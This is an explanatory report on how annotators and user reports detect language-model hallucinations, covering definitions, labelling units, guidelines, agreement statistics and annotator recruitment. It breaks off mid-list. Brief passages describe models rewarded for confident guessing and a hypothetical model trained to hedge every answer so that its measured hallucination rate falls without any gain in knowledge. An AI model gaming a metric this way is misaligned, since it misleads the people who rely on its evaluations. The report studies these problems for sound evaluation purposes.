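# How Human Annotators and User Error Reports Detect Hallucinations in Language Models

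## What a hallucination is and when people can catch it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The text is nearly always fluent, but some of it is wrong. A date may be off by a decade, or a court case may never have taken place, and readers can't spot the mistake from the wording alone. Researchers call these mistakes hallucinations. Annotators and users help developers find them. Developers pay or recruit annotators to label model outputs under written instructions, and may use doctors or lawyers for medical or legal answers. Users ask the models questions, and some report answers they know to be wrong.

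### An example with six claims

Take an invented case. A patient comes home from a clinic with a note in which the doctor prescribes amoxicillin, 500 mg three times a day for seven days, and sets a follow-up visit for 12 May. The patient pastes the note into a chatbot and asks for an explanation of the treatment. The chatbot replies:

> Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin. It kills bacteria, and it also works against the flu virus. Take 500 mg three times a day for ten days. Your follow-up visit is on 12 May.

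To check this answer, an annotator splits it into claims. A claim is the smallest part of an answer that a person can judge true or false by itself.

| Claim | What settles it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin | Medical knowledge | True |
| 2. It kills bacteria | Medical knowledge | True |
| 3. It works against the flu virus | Medical knowledge | False |
| 4. The dose is 500 mg three times a day | The doctor's note | Supported |
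| 5. The course lasts ten days | The doctor's note | Contradicted (seven days) |
| 6. The follow-up visit is on 12 May | The doctor's note | Supported |

The hallucination rate depends on whether we count answers or claims. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) counts an output as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false. The chatbot gave one answer, and two of its six claims were false, so its rate is 100% by that rule but two in six if we count claims.

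### Factual errors and faithfulness errors

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the source the model was given. Claim 3, about the flu, is a factual error because it conflicts with what people know about the world. Claim 5, about the ten days, is a faithfulness error, which means that the source contradicts it or does not support it, whether or not it is true. Many patients do take amoxicillin for ten days, but this patient asked about the doctor's note, and the doctor wrote seven.

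*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) makes much the same distinction, but also counts ignored instructions and faulty logic as failures of faithfulness. The idea of faithfulness is older than chatbots and comes largely from research on translation and summarization. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three annotators judge each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained something that the article did not support. In one example, a model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, but the year appeared nowhere in the article, which shows why "unsupported" and "false" need separate labels.

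Studies disagree on how often such additions are true. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the material brought in from outside the article was wrong. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) found that much of the unsupported content was accurate. The choice of model probably explains part of the gap, since Maynez and colleagues saw more true additions from models pretrained on large amounts of general text. Annotators can't tell whether a claim is true from whether the article supports it, so they have to check both.

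Both questions depend on the choice of reference, meaning the source an answer is checked against. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Someone asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions might not, because it is true. They propose stating in advance what counts as the truth and which source takes priority when sources conflict. For the patient's question, a sensible rule is to check the dose, the duration and the appointment against the note, and what the drug does against medical knowledge.

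*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or the user's input, so a false statement isn't always a hallucination. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and in December 2024 it says that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics. Paris had hosted them that summer, but the answer agrees with the training data, so under this definition it is a factuality error and not a hallucination. The paper separates the two because they need different fixes. Teaching a model to decline questions reduces hallucination in this sense but adds no knowledge, while correcting an outdated fact requires new information. The distinction is useful to an engineer who can search the training data. Annotators and users generally can't, and see only a wrong answer, so the Tokyo answer counts here as a factual error and therefore as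 a hallucination.

Published studies are often vague about what counts as a hallucination. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024. Most compared the output with the input text, and only seven papers checked it against outside knowledge. In eleven papers it was unclear what the annotators had checked against, and five gave no definition of hallucination. Hallucination rates from different studies may well measure different things.

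### Confident errors, hedged guesses and "I don't know"

The definition covers only claims that the chatbot "presents as fact". If the chatbot had written that such courses often last ten days but that it was not sure about this one, that would be a hedged guess. If it had replied that it could not tell how long the course lasts, that would be an abstention, and a poor one, since the answer is in the note. Neither would be a hallucination, because each would warn the patient to look elsewhere, which "Take it for ten days" does not do.

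Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for restricting the term to confident errors because these give the reader no cue to check them. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so.

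Under the rule, an annotator who splits an answer into claims has to keep each hedge attached to its claim, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true". Annotators should take the same care with vague wording. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. A model with poor information could give the vaguer answer and be right.

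Scoring that ignores these differences can make the worse model look better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini scored two points higher than the other model on right answers, but it also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A label sheet with only "right" and "wrong" as options would record the other model's abstentions, which made up 52% of its responses, as failures. A developer who trained on those labels would reward guessing.

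Even when a model is clearly and confidently wrong, it might have been able to produce the right answer. Kim and colleagues propose testing this by rewording the question, without adding hints, and checking whether any version produces the correct answer. If one does, they call the error a semantic illusion, and changing the prompt may be enough to fix it. If none does, they call it a confabulation, and fixing it probably requires outside information or retraining. About ten rewordings are enough for the labels to stabilize.

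### Where people come in during a model's life

Development starts with pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts it to predict each next word. People collect and filter the text, but nobody marks its sentences as true or false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that this kind of training leads to errors even when the text contains none. Their argument turns writing into sorting. Any model that generates answers can also sort them into valid and invalid: count an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then show that

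error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here V is the set of valid answers and E is the set of plausible wrong ones. δ is the gap between the probability the model gives to answers above the threshold and those answers' share of the training text. For birthdays, both subtracted terms are small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to keep δ low. A model can tell good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow any. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

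Such a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" So developers next train it on questions paired with good answers, some written by annotators. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the standard recipe around the time of ChatGPT's release used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of which other models had generated.

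In the next stage, the model generates its own answers, and training pushes it towards those that score higher. The scores can come from human judgments: annotators compare answers, and developers train a second model (a reward model) to predict their judgments and score the answers. Scores can also come from an automatic check, such as verifying a proof or running a software test, the two examples in *Controllable AI* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that developers often skip training on preferences altogether where such checks exist. No program can check an answer like the amoxicillin one this way, so scoring it requires human judgment, either directly or through a model that learned from it.

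Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, and annotators label outputs during testing. To release the model, the developer combines it with other parts, such as a chat window and web access, and people start using it. After release, developers gather user feedback and fix problems through further training or by connecting the model to databases of recent facts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

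People can catch the two errors in the example at different stages. An annotator could catch the flu claim before release if someone thought to ask about amoxicillin. The claim about ten days concerns a note that the doctor had not yet written at that point, so only someone who sees this conversation can catch it. Annotators can still test the model on similar notes and learn how often it misreads them.

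### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well any checker, human or automatic, performs. Suppose an annotator reviews answers containing 100 claims, 20 of which are false, and flags 15 claims in total.

| | Really an error | Really correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 77 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are errors, here 12 of 15, or 80%. Recall is the share of all errors that the checker flagged, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Either number is easy to raise on its own. An annotator who flags every claim reaches 100% recall but only 20% precision. An annotator who flags only the flu claim in the amoxicillin answer has 100% precision but 50% recall.

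Recall is much harder to measure than precision. A developer can find the precision of a batch of user reports by checking those reports. To find their recall, the developer needs the count in the second row, the eight errors that nobody flagged, and has to search through answers that nobody complained about to get it.

### Why automatic checks still need people

Software now does much of the routine checking, and model judges (language models prompted to grade another model's output) do it more cheaply than people. But someone has to establish whether the software is right. In HalluScoring 2026, a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers, teams trained their detectors on human labels, and the organizers used human labels to score them. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the competition's two datasets is based on 14,059 answers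 that people labelled by hand. The best detectors reached about 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every hallucinated answer ranks above every sound one. The organizers barred web search and large models, so stronger checkers may well do better, but testing that would also require labels.

Automatic methods can also miss confident errors, which matter most because the wording gives readers no sign of doubt. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the detectors flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors.

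Human labels are not always necessary. Liu and colleagues propose testing models in artificial worlds, such as games or simulated databases, where the rules determine whether each claim is true and software can generate the labels. This should work well for questions about a game, but a clinic has no complete set of rules from which software could generate labels.

Users may have evidence that no one else has. If the patient had asked about the treatment without pasting the note, an annotator who read the conversation later could have judged the claims about penicillin, bacteria and flu, but not the dose, the duration or the date. If the clinic had phoned to move the visit to 14 May, the chatbot's "12 May" would match the note and still be wrong. The patient would know at once, but a checker who had only the note could not discover the error. However, the same patient might well believe that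 amoxicillin treats flu, and would then have no reason to report claim 3.

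## Designing the annotation task

If the patient doesn't report the flu claim, an annotator has to catch it, and whether one does depends on the task the developer sets. If annotators only compare the answer with the doctor's note, they give the flu claim the same label as the true claim that amoxicillin is a penicillin, because the note mentions neither. A developer therefore has to decide what annotators label, which labels they choose from, what evidence they use and what they do with the errors they find.

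### The unit to label

Annotators can judge a whole answer, each sentence, each claim, or a span (a stretch of words they highlight). The table shows all four applied to the chatbot's answer about amoxicillin.

| Unit | What the annotator marks as wrong | Share wrong | What the label loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | The answer | 1 of 1 | Where the errors are, and how many |
| Sentence | "It kills bacteria, and it also works against the flu virus" and "Take 500 mg three times a day for ten days" | 2 of 4 | That the drug does kill bacteria and that the dose is right |
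| Span | "the flu virus" and "ten days" | 5 of 34 words | Why the words are wrong |
| Claim | Claim 3 (flu) and claim 5 (ten days) | 2 of 6 | Where the error sits in the text, and how claims connect |

Whole-answer labels are enough for comparing two models or blocking bad answers, but they give little help in deciding what to fix. Sentence labels are better for this, but a developer who deleted the two bad sentences would also delete the correct dose they contain.

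Careful annotators can highlight different spans in the same answer. One might highlight only "flu" and "ten", 6% of the words, while another highlights "it also works against the flu virus" and "for ten days", 29%. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, studied such differences in Mu-SHROOM, a public dataset of model answers in 14 languages in which several people highlighted the hallucinated words. In 22% of 6,280 pairs of differing English annotations, one annotator's highlights were nested inside the other's. In an illustrative example, the same prediction by an automatic detector scored from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the human labels covered characters, words, names or sentences.

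Belikova and Rykov propose a score that gives full credit to any highlight that lies inside the human annotator's highlight. The score doesn't penalize an annotator or detector for marking only "ten" where someone else marked "for ten days". However, their own test showed that it also gives full credit for highlighting a single character, so it works only alongside a measure of how much of the error the highlight covers.

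Claims avoid the boundary problem. Researchers had split text into small facts for years, but the claim became a common unit for checking language models with *FActScore* (2023), which scores an answer as

claims that a chosen source supports ÷ all claims in the answer

The amoxicillin answer would score 4/6, or 67%, if the source covered both the note and basic pharmacology. *FActScore* calls this score factual precision, which is different from a checker's precision. Factual precision doesn't account for what an answer leaves out, so a chatbot that replied only "Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin" would score 100% without helping the patient.

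*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists the assumptions behind the score: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source never conflicts with itself. The last two fit the patient's case poorly. How long to take the drug matters more than its chemical family, and if the clinic phones to move the visit, the call conflicts with the note.

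The score also depends on how the annotator splits the text. Separating "500 mg" from "three times a day" would give seven claims and an error rate of two in seven. Splitting can also lose part of a sentence's meaning. Suppose a patient has flu and a bacterial chest infection, and the doctor prescribes amoxicillin for the infection. The chatbot writes, "Your doctor prescribed amoxicillin because you have the flu." An annotator who splits this into "your doctor prescribed amoxicillin" and "you have the flu" would mark both claims true and miss the false reason.

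Later methods try to keep such links. The procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) splits each sentence into claims, replaces pronouns and incomplete names, restores missing links of time, cause and comparison, adds necessary context, and then checks that each claim is concrete enough to verify. *TriQua* (2026) stores simple facts as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches details such as cause or sequence where needed. Both methods use a language model to do the splitting.

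People can also split responses into claims, but slowly. For *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), two annotators corrected claim lists that a model had drafted. They could use only earlier text to work out what a pronoun meant, and they removed phrases such as "the video shows". Even with the drafts, they spent about 36 seconds on each sentence and another 48 seconds reaching consensus. Responses contained 25.6 claims on average.

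None of these units suits an agent, a system in which a model plans, searches and uses tools over many steps, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had annotators find the earliest step whose correction would make the final answer right. This was much harder than judging whether a run was hallucinated, with initial agreement of 77.9% compared with 98.9%. The definition also excludes false statements that leave the final answer correct, so a developer who cares about those still needs claim labels within each step.

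### The labels

The simplest scheme has two labels, hallucinated and not hallucinated. Many schemes that check claims against a document use three. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) labels a claim "supported" if the text implies it with the same people or things, values and dates. It labels a claim "contradicted" if the text directly backs an incompatible value or the opposite statement. Any other claim is labeled "not enough information".

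This scheme works well for the second half of the answer about the doctor's note. The note supports the dose and the visit, and contradicts the ten days. But all three claims about the drug are labeled "not enough information", though two are true and one is false. When an answer mixes information from a document with general knowledge, annotators need a second label for whether each claim is true.

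Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *ANAH*, built one of the more detailed schemes. Their dataset has about 12,000 labelled sentences from some 4,300 answers in English and Chinese. For every sentence, the annotator finds the passage in a reference document that bears on it, chooses a label, and corrects the sentence if it is wrong. One answer concerned the Persian mathematician Omar Khayyam:

| Sentence in the answer | Label | Correction |
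|---|---|---|
| He is best known for algebra and geometry | No hallucination | None |
| He wrote a "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle" | Contradictory | Change the title to "On the division of a quadrant of a circle" |
| He worked on the theory of numbers and helped develop the decimal system | Unverifiable | Delete the part about the decimal system |
| I hope my reply is helpful | No fact | None |

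The "no fact" label excludes pleasantries such as "I hope my reply is helpful" from the error rate. Without it, they would count as correct sentences, and a model that wrote more of them would look more accurate.

Annotating an answer by hand takes about 20 minutes, so GPT-4 drafted the labels and annotators verified and corrected them. Because of the cost, a follow-up, *ANAH-v2*, trained a model to do more of the labelling.

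Ji and colleagues used sentence labels to test whether errors lead to more errors. In English, 58.5% of sentences were hallucinated when an earlier sentence in the same answer was, compared with 14.6% when none was. They conclude that hallucinations accumulate, but combining answers from two different models could explain much of the gap. GPT-3.5 wrote some of the answers using a reference document, and about 9% of its English sentences were hallucinated. An early version of a smaller model, InternLM-7B, wrote the rest without a document, and 57% of its English sentences were hallucinated. A sentence that follows an error is more likely to be InternLM's, so a large gap would appear even if one error never caused another. Comparing sentences within each model's answers would be a better test.

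Severity needs its own label because "contradicted" and "false" don't indicate how much harm an error could do. *AraHalluEval* (2025), a framework for checking Arabic models, has annotators rate summaries from 1 (completely unfaithful) to 5 (fully faithful) and also records the proportions of correct and incorrect facts. An overall rating can fail to distinguish one dangerous error from several trivial ones. For medical answers, it is probably better to ask annotators whether a patient who believed each false claim would take the medicine differently. A patient who believed the ten-day claim, for example, would look for three more days of pills.

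### The evidence

Annotators often receive a question, a model's answer and a short reference answer. They can then apply either of two rules, which Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write out formally. For an answer a and a reference R:

- Faithfulness rule: a is hallucinated if R fails to support at least one of its claims.
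- Factual rule: a is hallucinated if at least one of its claims contradicts R, or is both specific and false.

Suppose the question is "What kind of drug is amoxicillin?" and the reference answer is "A penicillin".

| Model's answer | Faithfulness rule | Factual rule |
|---|---|---|
| A penicillin | Fine | Fine |
| A steroid | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| A penicillin, first sold in 1750 | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
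| A penicillin, usually taken by mouth | Hallucinated | Fine |

The rules give different results only for the last answer, which adds something true. Under the faithfulness rule, a model that gives fuller answers looks less reliable. That rule is right for a summary, where the reader expects nothing beyond the document, but wrong for an open question with a two-word reference answer.

Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from three small models, and human annotators labelled them under the factual rule. Annotators checked the reference first and could consult outside sources if it did not settle a specific claim. The researchers then compared these labels with automatic ones. Agreement depended on the wording of the rule as well as the judge's ability. Most model judges came closer to the human labels when their prompt described the factual rule instead of the faithfulness rule,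 largely because they flagged fewer acceptable answers.

The factual rule also has a gap. "Specific" covers things like names, dates and numbers, so annotators could miss a vague falsehood such as "it helps with most illnesses" unless the reference contradicts it.

It also matters whether annotators are required to look things up or only allowed to. An annotator who shares the patient's belief about flu will see no reason to check it. For topics where false beliefs are common, a developer should require a source for every claim, even those that seem obvious. This takes longer, but it catches errors that the annotator and the model share.

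### Marking, explaining or rewriting

Highlighting an error is quick, but a reviewer can't tell from the highlight alone what the annotator thought was wrong. If the annotator highlights "ten days" and adds "The note gives seven days," a reviewer can check the explanation in seconds. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a set of 4,000 Arabic questions and answers, includes a written explanation for each highlighted error.

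Instead of highlighting errors, annotators can rewrite the answer to correct it. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 150 Chinese answers from Mu-SHROOM, where up to six people had highlighted the errors in each answer. For the new experiment, 40 participants corrected the answers in a word processor that recorded every change. Four people worked on each answer, and they had to keep its original structure and style as far as possible. The researchers counted each token (a word or a piece of one) that a participant deleted as marked wrong.

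| Annotators who had to mark a token | Tokens per answer, highlighting | Tokens per answer, rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| At least half | 195 | 269 |
| At least three quarters | 87 | 226 |
| All | 30 | 157 |

Annotators who rewrote the text marked more of it than those who highlighted errors, and they agreed more often about what to mark. On average, 76% of pairs of rewriters treated a given token the same way, compared with 46% of pairs of highlighters. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that people concentrate harder when they have to produce a correct text.

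The experiment can't separate that effect from others. The highlighters could consult only Wikipedia, while the rewriters had Google or GPT-4o, so the rewriters may have had better evidence. Four people can also reach unanimity more easily than six. The rewriters also deleted some words that were true. One answer named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as the director David Sandberg's first film and added that it had won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. A participant changed the title to *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. The original film did win the prize, but the sentence no longer belonged in the answer, so some of the extra tokens are side effects of a correction.

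Rewriting took about four minutes per answer, which is reasonable if the developer wants corrected text anyway. If the aim is to count or locate errors, the annotator should also highlight the false words in the original answer.

### How one rule changes the count

A single line in the instructions can change which answers count as hallucinations. Alansari and colleagues explain that in HalluScore, one of the two datasets in the Arabic detection contest HalluScoring 2026, annotators labelled a wrong answer as an error and not a hallucination if the model expressed uncertainty. This matches the definition used in this report.

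In a hypothetical batch of 100 answers, 60 are right, 25 are wrong and confident, and 15 are wrong but hedged. The hallucination rate is 25% if only confident errors count and 40% if all errors count. If the developer then trained the model to add "I'm not certain" to every answer, the first rate would fall to zero, but the model would know no more than before, and its warnings would be useless because they would appear on right answers too. Annotators should label separately whether a claim is wrong and whether the model hedged it, so that the developer can see both rates.

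Splitting answers into claims can undo the rule by removing hedges. *EvoTrustRAG* uses a model to split answers and instructs it to leave out hedges. "The course may last ten days, but I'm not sure" would become "The course lasts ten days", and an annotator would label that claim a hallucination.

The rule also needs to define a hedge. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) counts a cautious answer as no hallucination, but phrases such as "many people believe" as a factual hallucination. Under this definition, "Amoxicillin might help with flu, but I'm not sure" is acceptable, while "Many people believe amoxicillin helps with flu" is a hallucination, even though it is literally true. The distinction makes sense because the second sentence reports a false belief without warning the reader that it is false. Few annotators would make this distinction without instructions.

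The contest's two datasets also differ in how annotators label an answer when the main answer is right but a detail is false. HalluScore annotators label it "no hallucination" and write down the false part, while HalluTruthQA annotators label the whole answer hallucinated. Under the HalluTruthQA rule, the hallucination rate that Alansari and Luqman report for Claude Opus 4 would rise from 33% to roughly 36%.

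The organizers combined both datasets for training, so detectors learned from answers labelled under conflicting rules. By the published counts, 1,600 of the 4,705 training answers came from HalluTruthQA, and all the test answers came from HalluScore. The winning team's score on unseen questions fell from 0.94 in development to 0.77 in the final test. Alansari and colleagues attribute the drop to harder test questions. The change in labelling rules may also have contributed, and relabelling the HalluTruthQA answers under the HalluScore rule would show by how much.

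### What a written guideline must settle

Published studies often leave such rules out. In the survey of 64 human evaluations, Schmidtová and colleagues found guidelines for 46, but only 25 included instructions for annotators and only six gave examples. Annotators using one definition had to mark an output "even if there is one stuff that is not correct". Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that every definition specify what to check against, whether a claim must contradict the source or merely lack support to be marked, and how many types of error to distinguish.

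Examples are most useful for borderline cases. The *AraHalluEval* guideline includes counterexamples, and it counts a grammatical mistake only if it causes a misunderstanding. Developers should also pilot a draft guideline on a small batch of answers and add the cases annotators disagree about as examples. Only seven of the surveyed evaluations reported a pilot.

For the clinic's chatbot, a guideline might settle these points:

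| Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| What is one claim? | One statement that can be true or false by itself. Keep the dose and its frequency together. |
| What must survive splitting? | Hedges, dates, negations and words such as "because". Replace "it" with the name of the drug. |
| What settles a claim? | The doctor's note for the dose, duration and visit. A named medical reference for what the drug does. |
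| When must annotators look something up? | For every claim about the drug, even if they feel sure. |
| Which labels can they use? | Supported, contradicted, unsupported or no claim, and separately true, false or unknown. |
| What if the sources conflict? | Label the conflict and send the claim to adjudication, a second review that decides disputed cases. |
| How do they treat hedges? | Record the hedge and judge the claim anyway. "Many people believe" is not a hedge. |
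| How serious is an error? | Serious if a patient who believed it would take the medicine differently or miss a visit. |
| What do they do with an error? | Highlight the fewest words that must change, write the correction and quote the source. |
| What about missing information? | Record it separately. It may be dangerous, but it is not a hallucination. |
| When is the whole answer hallucinated? | When at least one unhedged claim is false, or when the note contradicts or fails to support a claim about what it contains. |

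## Choosing annotators and measuring what they miss

An annotator can know every rule in such a guideline and still miss the flu claim. How often annotators miss errors depends on who they are, whether anyone checks their work, and how hard the errors are to notice.

### Crowd workers, trained generalists and experts

Developers recruit annotators from three main groups. Crowd workers take short jobs on websites such as Prolific, usually after reading a page or two of instructions. Trained generalists stay on one project and get feedback on their labels. Domain experts already know the subject.

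Crowd workers are the easiest to find, but their labels can be unreliable. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers recruited 165 people in the United States to label 20 texts, 10 easy and 10 hard. The crowd workers' labels matched those of the human coders less often than the language models' labels did. The task was general text labelling, but checking a long answer for errors takes at least as much patience.

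Training helps annotators, but they still make mistakes. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 fluent English speakers to compare each sentence of an answer with reference material averaging about 9,000 characters. The researchers audited the labels and explained repeated mistakes. After two rounds, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who gave the same label were right 89% of the time.

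Experts can judge claims that others can't, but they don't always agree. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two clinicians gave the same judgment on only 60.8% of 319 deliberately difficult medical questions. Experts can also overlook errors outside their usual concerns. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), scholars examined a chatbot's answers about research papers. The answers were full of made-up citation details, but the scholars rarely caught them, and one did so only because the chatbot had got that scholar's name wrong. In a later round, the researchers gave the scholars a list of error types, and particular kinds of hallucination were then among the errors they reported most.

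For the clinic's chatbot, trained generalists could compare the dose and the dates with the doctor's note. A pharmacist would be better for checking claims about what the drug does, but should still use a checklist and look up each claim, as the other annotators do.

### Qualification tests, pilots and second opinions

A qualification test asks candidates to check answers whose errors the developer already knows. The developer should score precision and recall separately, because a candidate who approves all 100 claims in a test with five errors will be right 95% of the time without finding an error.

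A pilot follows the test. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on German-language TikTok, recruited eight annotators and kept six. All six labelled the same 200 pilot items so that the researchers could see where the annotators disagreed. In the main round, three people labelled each of 950 items and one person labelled each of the other 3,800. An outside expert then relabelled 120 items from the test set without seeing the crowd's labels, which might have swayed the expert's judgment.

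Pilots can expose problems that aren't caused by careless annotation. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had annotators check 30 summaries before starting on the rest. This pilot showed that the annotators didn't know European sports terms and that some source passages contradicted themselves. The researchers removed the affected passages because nobody could have labelled their summaries reliably.

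In double labelling, two people label the same answer independently. Chen and colleagues began this way. If the two annotators disagreed about a sentence, the researchers added two more, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, they added another two. After the first third of the data, they dropped several weak annotators and had three people label the rest.

The Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method from 1979, can identify weak annotators without an answer key. It starts with the majority label for each item and estimates how often each annotator disagrees with it. It then gives the more reliable annotators more weight, re-estimates the labels, and repeats until the results stabilize. The method can penalize a correct annotator when most of the others share a mistake. For example, if most annotators believe that amoxicillin treats flu, one who knows it doesn't can look unreliable.

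Adjudication settles the disagreements that remain. A senior annotator or an outside expert can adjudicate, or the original pair can discuss the case. Bao and colleagues used discussion, and encouraged annotators to keep their original labels if they were confident. Agreement was as low as zero in the first round and rose sharply afterwards. Developers should publish the first-round figure, because agreement after a discussion partly measures how persuasive people are. Suggestions from a model can also sway annotators. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study in which people labelled what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators recorded their own labels before seeing the model's.

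All these procedures send disputed items to more people, so if two annotators both approve the flu claim, nobody checks it again.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement looks high when errors are rare. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, read the same 100 sections of text. Each flags five, and two of those are the same.

| | Ben flags it | Ben passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana flags it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
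| Ana passes it | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 94 sections out of 100. But if each had flagged five sections at random, they would still have agreed on most of them. Both would flag the same section 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time and both would pass it 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, which makes 90.5% by luck alone. Cohen's kappa measures how far they get from there towards perfect agreement:

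kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it can handle more than two annotators, missing labels, and ordered scales such as 1 to 5. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For Ana and Ben, alpha is also 0.37.

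Other coefficients give very different results for the same labels. Gwet's AC1 assumes much less agreement by chance when one label is rare, and for Ana and Ben it is 0.93. *MedHal* (2025) reports an AC1 of 0.83 for two doctoral students who checked a medical dataset and agreed 86% of the time. AC1 may be a fair choice for such data, but it isn't comparable with a kappa from another study. Publishing the whole table of counts is safest, because readers can then see that when Ana flags a section, Ben flags it only 40% of the time.

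Agreement coefficients don't show whether either annotator is right. If Ana and Ben had flagged the same five sections and both missed the flu claim, their kappa would still be a perfect 1.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

The overlap between two annotators gives a rough idea of how many errors both missed. Suppose that in a larger batch Ana finds 20 real errors and Ben finds 15, and that six are the same. Ben found six of Ana's 20, or 30%. If he finds 30% of all errors, his 15 must be 30% of the total, so the total is about 50:

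total errors ≈ (Ana's errors × Ben's errors) ÷ shared errors = (20 × 15) ÷ 6 = 50

Together, the two annotators found 29 different errors and missed about 21 others. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate assumes that an error Ana misses is no harder for Ben to find than any other, which is rarely true. Suppose the batch also contains 30 errors that rest on false beliefs Ana and Ben share, such as the one about flu. Neither finds any of them, so the three numbers in the formula don't change and the estimate stays at 50, although the real total is 80.

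This can happen even when annotators don't have identical beliefs, because some errors are easier to see than others. If a batch has 50 easy errors, which each person finds 60% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time, Ana and Ben will each find about 35 and share 18 or 19. The formula then gives a total of about 66 errors instead of 100. Figures from Chen and colleagues suggest that annotators may share mistakes in this way. If annotators who are right 77% of the time made their mistakes independently, two who agreed on a yes-or-no label would be right about 92% of the time, but the researchers measured 89%.

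The result is therefore usually a minimum. Pairing people with different backgrounds brings it closer to the truth. False alarms inflate the estimate because two people seldom raise the same one, so someone should confirm the flagged errors before applying the formula. The estimate is also unstable when the overlap is small. With four shared errors instead of six, it would be 75.

The overlap between annotators' marks can be small. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), one annotator marked 176 errors in a set of summaries and another marked 154. The researchers compared the two sets using F1, which combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1. The score was between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on how they matched the marks.

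### What first-pass annotators missed in medical answers

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, measured such misses directly by having people check disputed labels again. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions that patients or parents might ask about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. In 140 cases they had prompted the model to slip in a factual error. The labelled dataset, MDHJudgments, came out of four steps:

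1. Twenty first-pass annotators rated whole answers and then went through them section by section, with a new section at each line break. Eight were medical professionals, six were students training for medical jobs and six were AI researchers. The analysis covers 1,741 sections that contained claims and that at least two people had labelled.
2. A model judge, GPT-5, read the same sections and flagged possible errors. Its prompt said that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one.
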